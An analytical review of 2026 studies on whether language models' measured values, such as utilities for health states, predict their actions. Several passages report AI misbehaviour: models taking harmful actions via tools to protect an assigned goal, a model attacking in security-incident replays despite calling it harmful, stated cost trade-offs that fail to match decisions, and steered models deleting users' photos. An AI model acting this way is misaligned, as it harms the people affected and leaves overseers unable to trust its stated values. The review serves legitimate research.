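A model's conduct can't refute the claim that the number is a moral judgment, since plenty of people think they should give more to charity and don't. But the claim would be false if the number depended on things that the model itself would call irrelevant. The fitted values that ranked "undocumented immigrants" far above "illegal aliens" fail this test badly, because hardly anyone would defend the difference as a moral view.

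A question can partly construct the value it elicits. Most likely, the model will always place severe pain below slight pain, but its number for severe pain will vary with the method, say between 0.4 and 0.7. The ranking could then reflect something about the model even if the number mostly reflected the question.

The readings can also be true together. A model could learn from human writing how bad people consider severe pain, endorse that as a moral judgment, and act on it. Researchers therefore need to test directly how models act. Three recent experiments come close to doing this, but none uses health states.

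### Does a preferred outcome make a model try harder?

People usually work harder for something they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models do too. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people of some nationality or religion, saving a number of animals, or adopting a policy. Thurstone scores fitted to these choices predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy on average, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

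Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each of 8,400 comparisons, a model wrote one text when the promised outcome was in the top third of its own ranking and another when it was in the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better, without seeing what had been promised.

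| What differed between the prompts | Text expected to win | How often it won, ignoring ties | Clear effects, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome at stake | The one with the preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Added plea to do well | The one with the plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | The "world-class" one | 61.2% | 10 |

The 95% interval for the preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is small. The pleas show that the models could write better texts and that the judges could detect the improvement. Larger gaps between the two outcomes' scores made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason first, which Zhou and Ackerman tried on the essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't lead to better texts than a competition with no stated outcome.

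This is strong evidence that the fitted scores don't work as incentives, but weaker evidence that they don't guide conduct at all, because a preference between outcomes doesn't have to affect effort. A good translator works just as carefully for a client whose favourite charity they dislike. Developers presumably want the same of models, since a model that translated worse when it cared less about the beneficiaries would be a bad product. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations followed their preferences, while their performance on tasks mostly didn't. Health-state utilities are about choosing between outcomes, so the advice is a closer comparison than the task performance.

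The range of outcomes may also matter. Three of the four sets of outcomes involved saving lives, so even the low-ranked ones were mostly good. When Zhou and Ackerman promised that winning would fund something plainly harmful, the texts got worse. After refusals were removed, they won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no outcome at stake. But Zhou and Ackerman picked the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the drop may reflect that training rather than any weighing of how bad each cause was.

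### From severity scores to actions

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, come closer to health-state valuation because they measured how severe a model considers different harms and then made it trade those harms against an assigned goal. In their scenarios, Qwen 2.5 (32B) could protect the goal only by doing something harmful. The stakes ranged from short delays to 100 deaths.

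The model first compared 14 goals with one another and 18 harms with one another. A Bradley–Terry fit turned the answers into an importance score G for each goal and a severity score H for each harm. The model then faced all 252 combinations of a goal and a harm and had to pick one of two labels. Jaipersaud and Creager predicted the log-odds of the harmful choice with a simple formula:

log-odds = a + b × G − c × H

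For combinations left out of the fitting, the formula explained 56% of the variation, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone. The model had never compared a goal with a harm when it produced the scores, so the severity it assigned in one kind of question carried over to another. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure severity. However, a formula that gave every goal and every harm its own free adjustment explained 81%, so much of what affects the model's choices is specific to particular goals and harms and missing from their scores.

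Choosing a label is not yet acting. In a further test, Jaipersaud and Creager placed one of the two labels in the conversation as if it were the model's answer and then asked the model to act through a software tool. It took the harmful action in 98.1% of cases after the harmful label and in 3.4% after the other. If w is the probability that the model picks the harmful label, the probability of a harmful action is then

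0.034 + 0.947 × w

So the choice almost determines the action. But this is a mild test of conduct, because the model still had its supposed answer in its context and only had to carry it out.

The link between scores and actions weakens as the setting becomes more realistic. Jaipersaud and Creager wrote stories around 94 of the conflicts and varied how the model had to respond and how much it had to find out for itself.

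| How the model met the conflict | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| Full story, reply with a label | 37.5% |
| Full story, describe the next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Full story, call one of five tools | 73.8% |
| Simulated inbox, told that only the harmful action protects the goal | 45.3% |
| Simulated inbox, must infer this from open messages | 25.4% |
| Simulated inbox, must also find the messages | 2.8% |

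In 84% of the runs behind the last figure, the model never reached a decision, so it neither took the harmful action nor refused it. The low rate therefore doesn't show a strong aversion to harm.

Adding a story can also change the measured values greatly while mostly preserving their ranking. When the model answered with a label, adding a story lowered the log-odds of the harmful choice by about 7.5, but conflicts that had been riskier mostly stayed riskier (the rank correlation was 0.69). If the model had been evenly split on a conflict in the short prompt, it would choose harm in the story about 0.05% of the time. In a standard gamble with the steepness of the earlier worked example, a shift of 7.5 would move the indifference point by 0.44, enough to change a utility of 0.4 to 0.84 or −0.04.

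All this comes from one older model, but a gap between judgment and action also appears in a much newer one, Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the model often attacked in replays of a security incident, even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

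### The costs behind a diagnosis

Researchers can also work backwards from decisions to the trade-off they imply. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for medical diagnosis. Models read about patients who might have structural heart disease, diabetes, or a particular cause of fever or infant crying. Each model estimated the probability of the condition in one conversation and, in another, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

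The probabilities are essential, because a decision alone doesn't show how a model weighs mistakes. A model that diagnoses heart disease may be very worried about missing it, or may just think that it is likely. Suppose that a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are

- 1 − p for diagnosing the illness,
- 4p for ruling it out, and
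- 0.5 for deferring.

A model with these costs should rule the illness out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues worked backwards, using a random utility model to find the costs that best explained each model's decisions, given its own probabilities. They also asked each model what costs it would use.

The table shows how often each set of costs implied the decision the model made. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own probability estimate in the decision prompt and fitted the costs again.

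| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's statements of how bad each outcome would be matched its decisions less often than random guessing, which would match a third of the time because there were three possible decisions. Models generally exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. Asking a model outright for its indifference point may also be unreliable, because it too requires the model to describe its own trade-off.

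But the comparison is biased in favor of the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the same decisions that they then used for scoring. Some models also deferred nearly always in some of the tasks, and a low fitted cost for deferring will match such a model's decisions while revealing little about how it weighs illness against false alarms. The fitted costs also helped to predict something new, which is better evidence for them. When the researchers told a model which costs to use, its decisions improved more in the cases where the costs first fitted to it had suggested that they would (r = 0.56).

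The fitted costs also varied. Adding a probability to the prompt made models defer less, as if the cost of deferring had risen, although nothing about the patients had changed. These models roughly fit Fischhoff's middle position, because their trade-offs describe much of their behavior within one kind of prompt but depend partly on the prompt.

The same method could test whether 0.4 guides a model's conduct. A researcher could have an agent fill a clinic's cancelled appointments, where one patient will spend m months in severe pain if not seen and another will lose n months of healthy life. Nothing in the prompt would ask how bad pain is. An agent that values severe pain at u should be evenly split when

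n = (1 − u) × m

so with u = 0.4 it should be torn between ten months of pain and six months of life. If it is instead evenly split at three months, its conduct implies a utility of 0.7. The researcher should fit u on half of the bookings and check it on the other half, which would avoid scoring the fit on its own data.

### Pain in the model itself

Some researchers study whether models have states of their own that work like pain. They mostly ask about *functional* states, which have the causes and effects of pleasure or pain whether or not the model feels anything. None of the experiments below shows whether a model feels anything. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that functional states matter for safety as well as ethics, because they can affect what a model does.

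Early work, such as the 2024 points games by Keeling and colleagues, only described pain in the prompt. A model that gave up points to avoid the pain may just have been predicting how a creature in pain would act.

*AI Wellbeing* (Ren and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how good or bad a model's conversations are for it. According to Williams, the researchers showed 56 models pairs of transcripts, formatted as the model's own past conversations, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". They fitted Thurstone scores to the answers and separately asked for ratings from 1 to 7. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models and agreed more closely in more capable models. Models that could end a conversation were more likely to end those with low scores, though how much more likely varied a lot between models.

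Ren and colleagues also report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Choices between bundles can in principle supply one, because adding something with a value of zero makes a bundle neither better nor worse. On the health scale, zero means being dead. Severe pain valued at 0.4 is above that zero because the patient would still rather live, but hardly anyone would call it a good experience. A researcher who put both kinds of score on one axis would therefore misread severe pain as mildly pleasant.

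Williams accepts that this and two similar studies found internal states that vary in degree and respond systematically to events. But preferences, value judgments, beliefs about somebody's feelings and role-play could all produce the same evidence. For example, a model may end a conversation because it recognises the topic as inappropriate, and report sadness for the same reason. A state that works like pain should also make a model try to change the state itself, as a person with a headache takes a painkiller, but none of the three studies tested this.

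Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) ran such a test in *The Pain Axis*. They compared the internal activity of 25 open-weight models on sentences about pain with their activity on sentences about fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and other things. The difference gave a "pain direction" for each model, which the researchers could measure during a conversation or strengthen artificially. They then trained three Qwen 2.5 models to stop replying that an AI feels no pain, and offered them a choice between two buttons. The table gives the results for the 32B model. The random column shows the effect of adding an arbitrary pattern of the same strength.

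| Button chosen | No change | Random pattern | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve its pain, instead of doing nothing | 86% | 81% | 56% |
| Delete the user's photos, instead of doing nothing | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, instead of turning on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, instead of turning on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 88% |
| End the conversation, instead of continuing | 0% | 0% | 4% |

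If the direction worked like pain, strengthening it should have made the model choose the relief button more often, but the model chose it less often. It also chose destructive options more, including ones that offered it nothing. The model doesn't seem to prefer harm, because when Tagliabue and colleagues asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, the altered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. They suggest that the direction disrupts the model's usual avoidance of harm. The effect may also depend on strengthening the direction artificially. Conversations in which a user insulted and manipulated the model also activated the direction, but the model never chose a purely harmful button in the 560 choices that followed them.

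One result fits the idea that the state belongs to the model. Across the 25 models, activation of the pain direction was 0.43 standard deviations above the average conversation when harm was aimed at the model and 0.60 below it when a user was suffering. But the researchers measured the direction just before the model replied, so it may track the pain of whoever speaks next. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, emotion patterns were the same whether the emotion belonged to the model or to somebody else, and Williams counts this as evidence against treating them as the model's own feelings.

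Conversations about users' physical pain, such as a broken arm or a kidney stone, activated the pain direction least of the 21 kinds of conversation, even less than small talk. A researcher therefore couldn't use the direction to measure how bad a model considers a patient's severe pain, and would still have to ask the model to choose.
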